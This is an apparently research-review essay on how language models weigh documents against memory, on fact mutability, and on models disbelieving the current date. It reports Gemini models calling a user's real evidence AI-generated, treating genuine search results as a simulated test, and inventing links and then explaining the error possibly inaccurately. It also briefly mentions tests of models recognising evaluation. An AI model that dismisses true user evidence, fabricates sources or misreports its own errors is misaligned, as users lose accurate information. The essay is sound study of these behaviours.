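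These results also make the Nobel exchange harder to explain. ChatGPT 5.2 had already denied that María Corina Machado won the prize when Brian Earp pasted in the *New York Times* sentence, so the exchange resembles the two-turn condition. But GPT-5.5, a later model, changed its answer in 84% of such trials. An earlier answer alone seems insufficient to explain why ChatGPT 5.2 flatly rejected the sentence.

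### When the task calls for memory

In some tasks, following the document is a mistake even if the document is accurate. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) kept the facts the same and varied what the model had to do with them. One task was to copy a sentence from the document. Others were to answer from the document alone, to answer from memory alone, or to use both and explain how they disagreed.

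Sun and colleagues counted something as a model's belief only if the model affirmed it under several wordings and rejected the alternative. They then gave the model passages that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For a question about the origin of the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction might be that Mars's gravity caused them, and an absurd one that a dance party did.

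On the tasks that called for memory, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with it, 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly and 71.8% when the contradiction was absurd. This fits the ClashEval result, since believable contradictions lowered the score the most. Conflict also lowered scores on the tasks that called for the passage alone, where GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with an absurd passage than with an agreeing one. Conflict had little effect on copying. Stronger or weaker instructions changed the overall scores but not this pattern.

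GPT-5.2's 33.7% is much higher than the 6.1% of cases in which GPT-5.5 followed the document in *Three Regimes*, but both the models and the tests were different. *Three Regimes* used one unsupported sentence and warned the model of errors. Sun and colleagues used whole passages, and the plausible ones came from datasets of questions with two or more acceptable answers, so a model that switched to such an answer disobeyed the instruction but was not necessarily wrong. Telling a model to rely on its own knowledge therefore seems to protect it much better against an unsupported claim than against a well-supported one.

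Sun and colleagues also compared adding a rationale for the contradicting view with repeating the passage to the same length. The rationale made models rely more on the passage, which raised their scores on tasks that called for the passage and lowered them on tasks that called for memory. Repetition worked about as well or better on the passage tasks and distracted models less on the memory tasks. On tasks that asked for both views, however, the remaining errors leaned towards whichever answer appeared more often.

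The same conflict can distort the measurements, because many studies use a language model to mark answers. In one case, a passage recommended sandpaper and motor oil for toothache, and GPT-4o had to mark whether an answer based on it matched the reference answer, which was that home treatment is possible. The answer did match, but GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with human markers was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the humans' agreement with each other was 0.90. A model with an outdated memory could likewise mark a correct update as an error.

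### Measuring shifts that leave the answer unchanged

Most of these experiments record only the model's answer, so they miss shifts in probability that leave the most likely answer unchanged. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) defines two scores that capture these shifts.

The persuasion score of a document c for a question q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the answers with the document and the answers without it:

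KL(P(A|q,c) || P(A|q)) = Σ P(a|q,c) × ln[P(a|q,c) / P(a|q)],

where A stands for the model's answer and the sum runs over all possible answers a. The unit is the nat. The score is zero if the document changes nothing.

In the invented example of a page about Enrique Lores, the probability of "Chriss" fell from 0.90 to 0.55, that of "Lores" rose from 0.02 to 0.40, and that of all other answers together fell from 0.08 to 0.05. Counting the other answers as one, the score is

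0.55 × ln(0.55/0.90) + 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.02) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.08) ≈ 0.90 nats.

Nearly all of it comes from the rise of "Lores".

The susceptibility score describes the question rather than the document. It is the average persuasion score over all the documents the model might see, weighted by each document's probability. This average equals the mutual information between the document and the answer, which is how much knowing the document reduces uncertainty about the model's answer. The equality requires P(A|q) to be the average of the model's answer distributions over those documents.

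Suppose there are two equally likely documents, an old profile and a recent announcement. After the profile, the model is certain to say "Chriss". After the announcement, it says "Chriss" with probability 0.6 and "Lores" with probability 0.4. Averaged over the two documents, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The persuasion scores are 0.22 nats for the profile and 0.10 for the announcement, and the susceptibility is their average, 0.16 nats. Suppose instead that the question is the boiling point of water, and one page gives the right value while the other gives a wrong one. If the wrong page lowers the probability of the right answer only from 1 to 0.98, the susceptibility is 0.007 nats.

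In this example, the profile that agrees with the model's memory has a higher persuasion score than the announcement that contradicts it. The score measures how much the distribution moves but not in which direction. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a targeted score, which measures how much closer a document brings the model to a chosen answer. In its simplest form, this is the change in that answer's probability. For the page about Lores, it is +0.38 with "Lores" as the target and −0.35 with "Chriss". In the paper's tests of a small Qwen model on false statements about countries' official languages, some statements had high targeted scores even though the model's top answer did not match them.

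Du and colleagues applied their scores to six Pythia models, using 122 kinds of fact and short invented contexts. Contexts that mentioned the subject of the question were more persuasive than those that didn't. Adding "Definitely" to a claim made it more persuasive on yes–no questions. The one model they examined closely was less susceptible on subjects that appeared often in its training data, which agrees with the results on confidence and page views. The scores are approximate, because the researchers looked only at the first token of each answer. They also matched behaviour imperfectly, since contexts that changed the model's answer had significantly higher persuasion scores for only 59% of the open question types and 34% of the yes–no types.

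### Real documents

Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues reversed the usual design in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024). They took questions a model had answered wrongly from memory and gave it a genuine passage containing the right answer. This is closer to how retrieval is meant to work, since the model should trust the document over its memory.

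Across six sets of questions, three open models kept their wrong answer after reading a passage in 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. On average, Llama 2 7B and Mixtral 8x7B switched to the correct answer about 77% of the time and to a different wrong answer about 21% of the time. Misreading the passage was therefore a much more common failure than ignoring it.

A model was more likely to keep its remembered answer when that answer appeared somewhere in the passage. In one case, the question was who had been the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show. The passage named Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest, and the model kept its remembered answer, Beyoncé. When Llama 2 7B failed to update, its old answer appeared in the passage in 32% to 88% of cases, depending on the set of questions, compared with 5% to 28% of all conflicts. The old answer's presence raised the chance of a failed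 update by 4 to 11 percentage points.

To test whether the old answer itself caused the failures, Kortukov and colleagues first blanked out part of it in the passages. This reduced failures by less than two percentage points. They then added the old answer after the passage, labeled "Unrelated text". For Llama 2 7B on Natural Questions, the share of answers the model failed to update rose from 1.4% to 12.5%.

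This matters for facts that change because documents about a change usually mention the old value. PayPal's filing, for example, names Chriss and Jamie Miller as well as Lores, so the document that should correct a model's memory of Chriss also contains his name. Counterfactual documents made by swapping every mention of a name cannot show this effect because they no longer contain the old answer.

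Models may still fail more often than these low rates suggest when their memories are stale. Kortukov and colleagues selected questions that the models got wrong, and many of those answers were probably guesses. A model's memory of Chriss comes from years of text that was correct at the time, and stronger memories are harder to override. The researchers also always supplied a single relevant passage, which a real search does not guarantee.

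Augenstein describes a comparison using real search evidence, in which models had to check claims against retrieved web pages. The models made more use of pages that closely resembled the question, came from fact-checking sites or were published after the claim. They used long pages less faithfully. No single feature of a page reliably predicted whether a model would use it. In a separate experiment with altered passages, Augenstein's group found that facts that change regularly were harder to update than facts that never change.

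## Facts that change and facts that do not

A document that names a new chief executive is more likely to be right than one that gives a dead novelist a new birthplace, even if both are equally well written. Models should therefore accept the first more readily, but if facts that change regularly really are harder to update, they do the opposite. Mutability, the likelihood that a kind of fact changes over time, can help a model tell a real update from an error, and the model can judge it without knowing the new value. Models seem to take some account of mutability when they decide whether to search, since Phukan and colleagues found that they check whether someone still holds office more readily than whether someone is still alive. They seem to use it much less once a document is in the context.

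### What the cue is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much difference mutability should make. In this illustration, with invented figures, a document asserts a new value for a fact. The chance of seeing that claim is 0.9 if the fact has changed and 0.01 if it has not. For a chief executive, suppose the chance of a change since the cutoff is 10% before the model reads anything. Then

P(changed | document) = (0.10 × 0.9) / (0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.090 / 0.099 ≈ 91%.

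A birthplace cannot change, but someone may correct the record. Suppose the chance of that is 0.01%. Then

P(changed | document) = (0.0001 × 0.9) / (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 1%.

The document multiplies the odds of a change by 90 in both cases, so the final odds differ only because the prior odds differ.

The prior probability of a change should also grow as the model's memory ages. If the chance of a new chief executive is 10% a year, the chance of at least one change in three years is 27%, and the same document makes the new name 97% likely. A less reliable source makes the new name less likely. If the chance of seeing the claim when nothing has changed is 0.1 instead of 0.01, the new name is only 50% likely under the original 10% prior. For the birthplace, even a second, independent document as reliable as the first would raise the probability of the new value to only about 45%.

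A fact's mutability doesn't help a model tell a true announcement from a forged one about the same company, because both start from the same prior of 10%. The calculation also assumes that the model's memory was right at the cutoff. But models misremember many birthplaces, and a model whose memory of one is unreliable should accept a correction much more readily than a prior of 0.01% implies.

### Testing true and false documents on both kinds of fact

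*When Facts Change* (Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, 2026) tested whether models use mutability in this way. Its dataset, WikiRecentChanges, comes from a December 2025 copy of Wikidata, a public database of facts linked to Wikipedia. The dataset has roughly 2,400 stable facts, such as birthplaces and parents' names, and about as many updated ones, which Wikidata dates to 2025. Most of the updated facts concern sports teams, positions held, awards and chairpersons.

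For each fact, the language model Qwen-3-14B wrote a true paragraph of a few sentences, paraphrased from Wikipedia, and a counterfactual one with a plausible wrong answer. For example, the baseball player Juan Soto joined the New York Mets, but in one counterfactual paragraph he joined the San Diego Padres. Another changes his birthplace from Santo Domingo to Havana. A model that uses mutability should accept the true paragraph about the team and reject the false one about the birthplace. Mutability gives it no reason to reject the false paragraph about the team, so it has to rely on other signs.

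The division into stable and updated facts is imperfect. Wallat and colleagues count religion, citizenship and political party as stable, although people change them. They also count 441 awards as updated facts, but a new award does not make an older one false. They had Qwen-3-14B rate the mutability of the facts. It rated 419 of the stable facts as medium or high and 454 of the updated facts as low or none.

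They tested eight open models, all with cutoffs before 2025 except Phi-4-mini, whose cutoff is March 2025. Without documents, the seven models with reported results answered 34% to 57% of the stable questions correctly but only 4% to 12% of the updated ones. They then added one paragraph per question and told the models to evaluate it critically and not to rely on it by default. The table shows how often each model gave the paragraph's answer.

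| Model | True paragraph, updated fact | False paragraph, updated fact | False paragraph, stable fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 83.0% | 91.9% | 95.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 83.2% | 88.9% | 94.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.5% | 86.1% | 91.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 80.5% | 86.2% | 87.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | 68.0% | 75.2% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.9% | 84.6% | 81.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.5% | 44.7% | 58.6% |
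| GPT-OSS-120B | 63.7% | 60.6% | 57.8% |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave the new value for 63.7% of the updated facts and accepted the falsehood for 57.8% of the stable ones. The other models, all smaller, accepted more of both, except GPT-OSS-20B, which accepted fewer of the true updates. The two false-paragraph columns most directly test whether a model uses mutability as a cue, because both contain invented claims and differ mainly in the kind of fact. A model that used the cue would accept many more false claims about teams than about birthplaces. Six of the eight models did the reverse. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS-120B accepted more false claims about teams, but only by about three percentage points.

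Accepting a false birthplace is less of a failure if the model could not have given the real one. The two GPT-OSS models accepted falsehoods about stable facts much less often when they had answered correctly without a document. GPT-OSS-120B accepted 77.4% of the falsehoods about facts it had got wrong, but it still accepted 43.0% of those about facts it had got right, even though such facts essentially never change. Wallat and colleagues conclude that being able to answer correctly makes little difference to whether a model accepts a paragraph. Their figures do not support this for the GPT-OSS models, but they do for the smallest models, such as the DeepSeek one, which accepted 91.2% of the falsehoods even about facts it had got right.

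Larger models relied on their memory more often. When given a false paragraph about a stable fact, GPT-OSS-120B repeated its closed-book answer 42.5% of the time, compared with 16% to 20% for the five models with 8 billion weights or fewer. Training probably matters too, because Llama 3.3 70B has over three times as many weights as GPT-OSS-20B but accepted far more falsehoods about stable facts.

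### Noticing the conflict, recognising mutability and acting on it

Six of the eight were reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. To find where these models went wrong, Wallat and colleagues divided the use of mutability into three steps. The model has to detect that the document contradicts its memory, identify whether the fact is of a kind that changes, and accept or reject the document on that basis. They used Qwen-3-14B to look for each step in 1,000 pieces of reasoning about stable facts with false paragraphs and 1,000 about updated facts with true ones. The model being tested had correctly answered half of the stable-fact questions from memory.

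| Found in the reasoning | Qwen 3 8B, stable | Qwen 3 8B, updated | GPT-OSS-120B, stable | GPT-OSS-120B, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict with memory | 16.8% | 10.2% | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| Whether the fact can change | 16.9% | 29.4% | 79.0% | 90.9% |
| Mutability used to accept or reject | 3.1% | 25.3% | 3.5% | 62.9% |

Qwen 3 8B mostly failed at the first step. It had half of the stable answers in memory but mentioned a conflict only 17% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B did much better at that step. In 79% of the stable cases it discussed whether the fact could change, but it used that judgement in only 3.5% of them. For example, it could write that a birthplace is permanent and then decide about the document on other grounds, or simply accept it.

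The low rate of noticed conflicts for updated facts is harder to interpret, because a model may have no old value in memory to conflict with the new one. In one example, GPT-OSS-20B had to name the footballer Adriano Grimaldi's team. It wrote that the paragraph described 2025, which was after its cutoff, and that it had no other information, so it accepted the club in the paragraph as plausible.

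The rates in the table probably come from runs in which the prompt asked about mutability. With that prompt, GPT-OSS-120B used mutability in about 60% of its reasoning about updated facts, close to the 62.9% in the table. Models used mutability less with the standard prompt. GPT-OSS-120B's rate for updated facts was about 20%, and no model's rate for stable facts exceeded 1.3%.

### Stating the date and asking about mutability

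Wallat and colleagues also tried two changes to the prompt. The first added today's date and the model's cutoff. The second added these and told the model to pay special attention to whether the answer would change over time. GPT-OSS-120B's acceptance rates changed as follows.

| Prompt | True paragraph, updated fact | False paragraph, updated fact | False paragraph, stable fact |
|---|---|---|---|
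| Standard | 63.7% | 60.6% | 57.8% |
| With date and cutoff | 70.6% | 65.5% | 57.0% |
| Also asking about mutability | 74.5% | 74.1% | 57.5% |

The prompts made the model more likely to accept both true and false claims about changeable facts. By the last prompt, it accepted false updates as often as true ones. GPT-OSS-20B's acceptance rates rose even more, from 51.5% to 71.6% for true updates and from 44.7% to 68.9% for false ones. Most of the smaller models already accepted nearly everything, and their rates changed by only a few points.

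For facts that change, accepting more updates, both true and false, is roughly what Bayes' rule implies, since a reminder that a model's memory is old should raise its estimate that something has changed. False updates are accepted along with true ones because knowing that a fact can change doesn't help tell them apart. On the real web, true reports of a new chief executive or team are presumably much more common than forged ones, so the trade would usually be worth making. The result for stable facts is harder to justify. A model that considers whether birthplaces change should become less likely to accept a new one, but GPT-OSS-120B accepted as many falsehoods as before and GPT-OSS-20B accepted slightly more.

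Wallat and colleagues infer that a model's written reasoning does not reliably determine its answer. When GPT-OSS-120B was asked about mutability, it used mutability in its reasoning about updated facts 60% of the time, up from 20%, but its share of correct answers rose by only 11 percentage points. OLMo 3 7B's share did not rise.

GPT-OSS-120B unexpectedly used mutability less often in its reasoning about updated facts when the prompt dated the paragraph to 2025, after the model's cutoff. The rate was 20.2%, compared with 28.1% when the prompt gave no date and 35.6% when it dated the paragraph to 2023. Qwen 3 8B showed the same pattern. Wallat and colleagues suggest that models with knowledge up to 2024 used the 2023 date to dismiss the paragraph as outdated. The paragraphs described events of 2025, so the 2023 date contradicted the text, whereas a model could reasonably dismiss a real document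 from 2023 as outdated. The experiment measured only the reasoning, so it does not show whether a correct date helps a model choose the right answer.

### Do changing facts resist documents?

Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) found in *DYNAMICQA* that changing facts are harder to update than unchanging ones. They compared 2,500 "static" questions with 2,495 "temporal" ones, using Wikipedia passages in which they had replaced the answer with a similar name. A model counted as persuaded if it switched to the answer in the passage. Llama 2 7B was persuaded in 78% of the static cases and 61% of the temporal ones, Mistral 7B in 71% and 52%, and Qwen2 7B in 61% and 45%.

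They attribute this to the training data, which contain several values for a fact that has changed, so the passage has to overcome competing answers. In support of this, the models gave the replacement answer a lower probability on temporal questions before reading the passage. But semantic entropy, which should be high when a model holds competing answers, was unrelated to how far a passage shifted the model (a correlation of 0.003). Another possibility is that people write more about facts that change. *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (Özer and Yıldız, 2025) found, in tests with dated versions of Wikipedia pages, that closed-book accuracy tended to rise with the number of times a fact had changed, perhaps because frequently updated pages appear more often in training data.

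In *MuLan*, Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) found the opposite of the DYNAMICQA result. They gave a model a new value for a fact in a prompt that began "Imagine that" and checked whether it completed a sentence with that value. Most of the six models did so more often for facts that change. The chat version of Llama 2, for instance, used the new value for 53% of facts that change and 40% of facts with one permanent answer.

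Fierro and colleagues also showed that the models' internal activity contained the information needed to tell mutable facts from facts with one permanent answer. A simple classifier they trained on that activity was right at least 85% of the time on kinds of fact it had not seen in training, compared with 64% for a classifier that used only the words of the sentence templates. GPT-OSS-120B therefore probably has information about mutability that it fails to act on.

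In *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026) reproduced the results of both experiments, then tried each study's method on the other's data. On the MuLan data, changing facts were easier to update with either method. On the DYNAMICQA data, changing facts were harder to update for three of the four models tested with the MuLan method. So the two studies disagreed mainly because their data differed.

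The two datasets define change differently. Fierro and colleagues classified facts by kind, so a head of government is mutable and a birthplace is not. Marjanović and colleagues counted edits in Wikidata and called a fact temporal if it had more than one. Dey and colleagues point out that 1,369 of the 2,495 temporal facts have an edit count of exactly 2, which may reflect a correction or a different spelling. Marjanović and colleagues' dataset also uses the same kinds of question for temporal and non-temporal facts, including who directed a film, which does not change however often someone edits the entry.

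This also helps explain why Jeripity Venkata found no clear effect of edit counts. Across 450 PopQA questions, the coefficient for edits was +0.02, statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with −0.92 for page views. A likely reason is that the two studies counted different things. Marjanović and colleagues counted edits to the individual fact, with a maximum of 23. Jeripity Venkata counted edits in the revision history of the question's subject, which averaged about 70, most of them probably unrelated to the fact in question. Jeripity Venkata suggests instead that DYNAMICQA contains facts that really change, such as who the prime minister is, whereas PopQA is mostly about settled ones. This seems less likely, because Marjanović and colleagues also took their static and temporal questions from PopQA. The effect they found was also weak, since edits, popularity and entropy together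 explained only 14% of the variation in persuasion.

I therefore wouldn't conclude that changing facts are generally harder to update with documents. When researchers classify facts by kind, which is closer to what mutability means, most models update changing facts at least as easily as permanent ones. Even that result is not firm, because when Dey and colleagues repeated the MuLan test on three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, changing facts were clearly easier to update only in the middle size.

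### When memory holds both values

A model may give an outdated answer even when the new one is in its memory. For example, it may have learned the names of both the old office-holder and the successor but still give the old one, which is called an intra-memory conflict.

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, measured how often a model favours an outdated answer even though it has learned the newer one. They collected 8,746 handovers between 2010 and 2024 in posts such as head of state, chief executive and head coach. For each handover, they compared the probabilities that a model gave to the older and newer names, first for a plain question and then for one that began "As of" and a date in the newer holder's term. They kept only the handovers for which the dated question gave the newer name an average probability of about 5% or more per token, as a sign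 that the model had learned it. They counted a conflict when the older name was more probable for the plain question and the newer name was more probable for the dated one.

Among the handovers that passed the filter, the rate of conflict ranged from 4.1% for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the smallest of four open models, to 10.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. It was highest for heads of state, at up to 23.5%. In these conflicts, putting a date in front of the plain question made the newer name more probable 61% to 81% of the time. An instruction to answer with the most current fact did so only 15% to 42% of the time. The date succeeded partly because Hossain and colleagues had selected cases in which another dated question already favoured the newer name. The instruction's weaker effect is more informative, because it suggests that without a specific date these models cannot easily identify which of two remembered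 values is current.

These were base models, which developers have not yet trained to act as assistants, and the test compared two given names. When the models wrote freely, they often named nobody, and no method consistently got them to produce the newer name. The rates therefore do not show how often a chatbot gives an outdated answer for this reason. Hossain and colleagues also trained a detector to recognise conflicts from the model's internal activity, but it scored only 0.47 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. Software that could detect such cases could add a date to the question instead of running a search.

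Deployed models show the same behaviour, sometimes to a much greater degree. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) asked 67 models which province old addresses belong to. When the prompt mentioned the reform, at least 20 models showed they knew about it by giving only the new province for at least half of the relevant questions. When the prompt didn't mention it, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province for at most 11% of the same questions. Adding "as of" and a recent month raised the rate to as much as 100%.

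Considering how often this kind of fact changes would not have helped the models much here. Provinces normally stay the same for years, so the models would have had little reason to doubt the old map. The plain questions also quoted the full old address, including the old province, which may have led some models to answer with that province. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the better models, gave the new province alone for just 41 of 80 addresses when the question contained no date.

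## What date the model thinks it is, and disbelief in recent events

A language model has no clock, so unless the context gives the date, it can only infer it from its training data, and its guess usually falls near the end of those data. This may be why many models gave Vietnam's old provinces until the question contained a recent month. Most chat products therefore put today's date in the prompt, but some models still reason as if the last year of their training data were the present. The term "date disbelief" covers both cases where a model rejects the stated date and cases where it rejects events after its cutoff as not real.

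### How a model places the present

Two ways of measuring a model's inferred present come from van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* One uses verb tense. Someone writing in 2023 would continue "In 1960 there" with "was" and "In 2040 there" with "will". The researchers gave models the words "In [year] there" for a range of years and compared the probabilities of past forms with those of present and future forms. The tense-based year is the first year y for which

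P(was or were | "In y there") < P(is, are or will | "In y there").

In tests of 13 base models, the tense-based year differed from the training cutoff year by 0.85 years on average. It was earlier than the cutoff year in eight models, the same in four and later in one. The lag is consistent with the scarcity of text about the last months before a cutoff.

The models' knowledge of events was much more out of date than their use of tense. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked two OLMo 2 models, whose training data end in December 2023, for the latest instance of 18 recurring things, such as the host city of the Summer Olympics or the winner of the Nobel Peace Prize. The base versions gave the answer that was current in 2023 for 4% of the prompts and a real but older answer for 81%. The same models used tense as if the present were 2023 and 2024. So a model can write about 2022 in the past tense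 and still name an Olympic host from years earlier as the latest.

The other measure is to ask the model what year it is, using ten different prompts. Base models gave scattered answers. For the smaller OLMo 2 model, which has 1 billion weights, the answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a base model on example responses, it answered 2023 every time. The examples largely determine which year it gives. When van Adrichem and colleagues added 200 to every year in the fine-tuning data, the model answered 2223. When they removed all examples containing years, it consistently answered 2021.

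A chat model's answer to "What year is it?" comes mostly from fine-tuning, while its use of tense comes from the much larger body of pretraining text. The two normally agree because both sets of data end at about the same time, but they can differ when a prompt gives a different year.

### Stating the year in the prompt

Van Adrichem and colleagues put the sentence "The current year is", followed by a year, into the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) and tested every year from 1900 to 2250. A version of the small OLMo 2 model that they had fine-tuned with such a sentence in its system prompt named the stated year 94.6% of the time. The year implied by its verb tenses matched the stated year only 1.7% of the time and always fell between 2019 and 2030. A version fine-tuned without the sentence named the stated year 50.7% of the time and matched it in tense 1.4% of the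 time.

Other models varied a great deal.

| Model | Named the stated year | Tense matched the stated year |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The 94.6% and 1.7% results are an extreme case. Qwen 3.5 27B changed its tense to match the right year more than half the time, and Gemma 3 4B did better on tense than on naming the year. But no model in the study reliably changed both the year it named and its tense.

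The test is also harder than ordinary use, because it requires an exact match and includes years centuries away from the training data. A deployed model usually has to move forward by only a year or two. The small OLMo 2 model shifted its tense-based year to 2029 when the system prompt gave that year, but its tense-based year was 2024 when the prompt gave 2041. Editing the weights directly to change tense brought the tense-based year within six years of all eight targets tried, but the model still named 2022 or 2023 when asked the year.

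Van Adrichem and colleagues did not test whether a model is more likely to reject news when the year implied by its use of tense is outdated. This seems plausible, since such a model can repeat that it is 2026 while still treating sentences about 2025 as being about the future.

A stated date also changes answers that have nothing to do with time. Many open models come with a chat template, code that formats each request and often inserts the current date. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, changed only that date for six models on tests of general knowledge, arithmetic, instruction-following and programming. Changing it from one date to another between 2024 and 2026 switched a median of 6.6% of the answers between right and wrong. Moving it by one day switched 4.3%. Most of the switches cancelled out, so accuracy typically changed by about two percentage points.

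Most of this probably has little to do with how the models understand dates. Changing the batch size, the number of prompts the computer processes together, switched 4.2% of the answers, almost the same as changing the date by one day. But some remote dates lowered accuracy far more. Zahran and colleagues searched for harmful dates in any year and found one in 3846 that lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on general knowledge by 36.5 percentage points. A date in 1941 lowered Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on the same test by 18.8 points. Most of the losses in the two Llama models came from refusals to answer. Their templates also state the knowledge cutoff, so the prompt gave a cutoff in one line and a date long before or after it in the next. But an odd date alone is not enough to cause this. The first days of 1970 and 2000, which a computer with a faulty clock might supply, did no more harm than ordinary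 dates, and the other four models lost no significant accuracy even on the dates the search selected.

### Evidence from the user and evidence from a search

The best-known case of date disbelief comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla. He had access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release on 18 November 2025. *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, a TechCrunch article that BusinessGhana republished, recounts the conversation. The model insisted that the year was still 2024, apparently because its training data ended then. Karpathy told it the date and showed it news articles, images and Google search results. Gemini replied that he was trying to trick it, called the material AI-generated and listed details in the images that supposedly proved this.

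Karpathy then noticed that the model's search tool was off. With the tool on, Gemini looked up the date and the headlines, accepted them and apologised. The stories it confirmed included a delay to the video game *Grand Theft Auto VI*.

Karpathy had already shown the model search results before it could search, but now they came from its own search tool instead of from him. Everything in the context reaches the network as tokens, but special markers separate the user's messages from tool output, so a model can learn during training to treat them differently. It is sensible to trust tool output somewhat more, because a user can fake a screenshot in minutes, while faking the results of a live search is much harder. The same reasoning may explain why ChatGPT rejected the *New York Times* sentence that Brian Earp pasted into a conversation about the Nobel Peace Prize.

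Models do not always distrust users this way. In Jeripity Venkata's experiments, they mostly accepted a bare false sentence about something like a film's director. A model can accept a different director without changing anything else it takes to be true, but if it accepts that it is November 2025, it must also accept that everything it treats as current may be out of date, and many surprising reports become credible at once.

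A single conversation, known only from Karpathy's account, cannot settle the matter. The search gave Gemini a more trustworthy channel, but it also gave Gemini new evidence that the model had chosen itself. A proper test would give a model the same articles once in a user's message and once as search results.

Users had described similar behaviour in the previous model. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one person found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right date in the consumer web app but kept giving the date as May 2024 in AI Studio, Google's site for developers. Another participant explained that the web app gives models tools, including search, that they can use to look up the date. A third had shared a security camera picture with the model, which responded that the year on it was wrong. When the user played along, the model's replies accepted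 the information from 2025 but still gave the current date as April 2024, and described the user as sending messages back from the future.

### Real search results taken for a simulation

A model may still disbelieve the current date after searching. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, published by Jeff Kaufman on 12 February 2026, quotes from the reasoning that Gemini 3 Pro displays before it answers. Asked who led the US Department of War, the model searched and correctly answered Pete Hegseth. But in its reasoning, it had treated the news reports it found as signs of an "alternate reality or satire" because they were dated 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term with JD Vance as vice president.

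Another question was about Vance hosting an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show* from the White House. Gemini's reasoning described the search results as "almost certainly simulated" and as part of a scenario in which Trump had won the election. It concluded that someone was testing how it handled information about the future. The prompt gave the date as 12 February 2026, and the model treated this as further evidence of a test. When asked which language models were at the frontier, it classed GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as speculative. For a question about the most surprising events of 2026 so far, it considered whether the system clock was wrong, whether the user wanted a forecast, and whether it was in a testing mode.

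Gemini should have treated the stated date as evidence that the conversation was real, since any genuine conversation in February 2026 that includes the current date will include one from that month. It seems to have treated 2026 as a very unlikely current year, which would make a prompt with that date look like part of a fiction.

The assumption that the present date is the training cutoff is wrong for almost any deployed model. Developers release a model some months after its cutoff, and people keep using it for a year or more. The version of ChatGPT that *Wired* asked about Maduro was about 15 months past its cutoff. If a developer releases a model 8 months after its cutoff and withdraws it 14 months later, all of its conversations take place between 8 and 22 months after the cutoff, or 15 months on average if use is steady.

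The training data probably encourage the mistake. In text collected up to 2024, nearly every description of events in 2026 is a forecast, a plan or fiction. A model that has learned this pattern would tend to read a real report from 2026 the same way, which also fits the finding that its verb tenses stay near the cutoff. A commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* guesses that training models to resist attackers might also contribute. Attackers often try to take control of a model by persuading it of strange things about its situation, so a model trained to resist them might become suspicious of reports that are strange but true.

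Kaufman found that Gemini nearly always arrived at a reasonable answer, but it used extra time and computation because much of its reasoning went into building scenarios in which the search results could be true. Kaufman chose the examples and did not count how often Gemini reasoned this way, but in those examples, disbelieving the search results did not necessarily lead to a wrong answer.

A model's mistake about the date may sometimes make its work worse. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, another report on Google's forum, a user had Gemini convert a website to a new format in Antigravity, Google's coding tool. The model offered to add links supporting some of the site's claims about a war, but none of the links worked. When the user asked about them, the model replied that it had taken 2026 to be in the future. The Gemini web app gave the same user several current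 links. The model's explanation may be wrong, because models also invent links for other reasons and do not always describe the causes of their errors correctly. The coding tool may not have searched for links at all.

### Tracing date disbelief to fine-tuning

In 2026, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team looked for the source of date disbelief in Gemini's training. The team's earlier comparison, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, had pointed to supervised fine-tuning. The team had taken versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, meaning initially trained on large amounts of text, and fine-tuned them on Gemini's usual examples. These versions scored much like the released models on a range of safety tests, including a measure of how often they recognised that they were being tested. Later stages of training, such as reinforcement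 learning, which rewards good outputs, had little effect on these scores.

The follow-up, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, measures date disbelief with 800 prompts that ask a model to summarise documents dated 2026. Another language model reads each response, including the reasoning, and marks whether it expresses doubt that the year is 2026. Gemini 3 Flash showed date disbelief after fine-tuning on Gemini's own examples, but Olmo 3, an open model, did not after fine-tuning on Olmo's examples.

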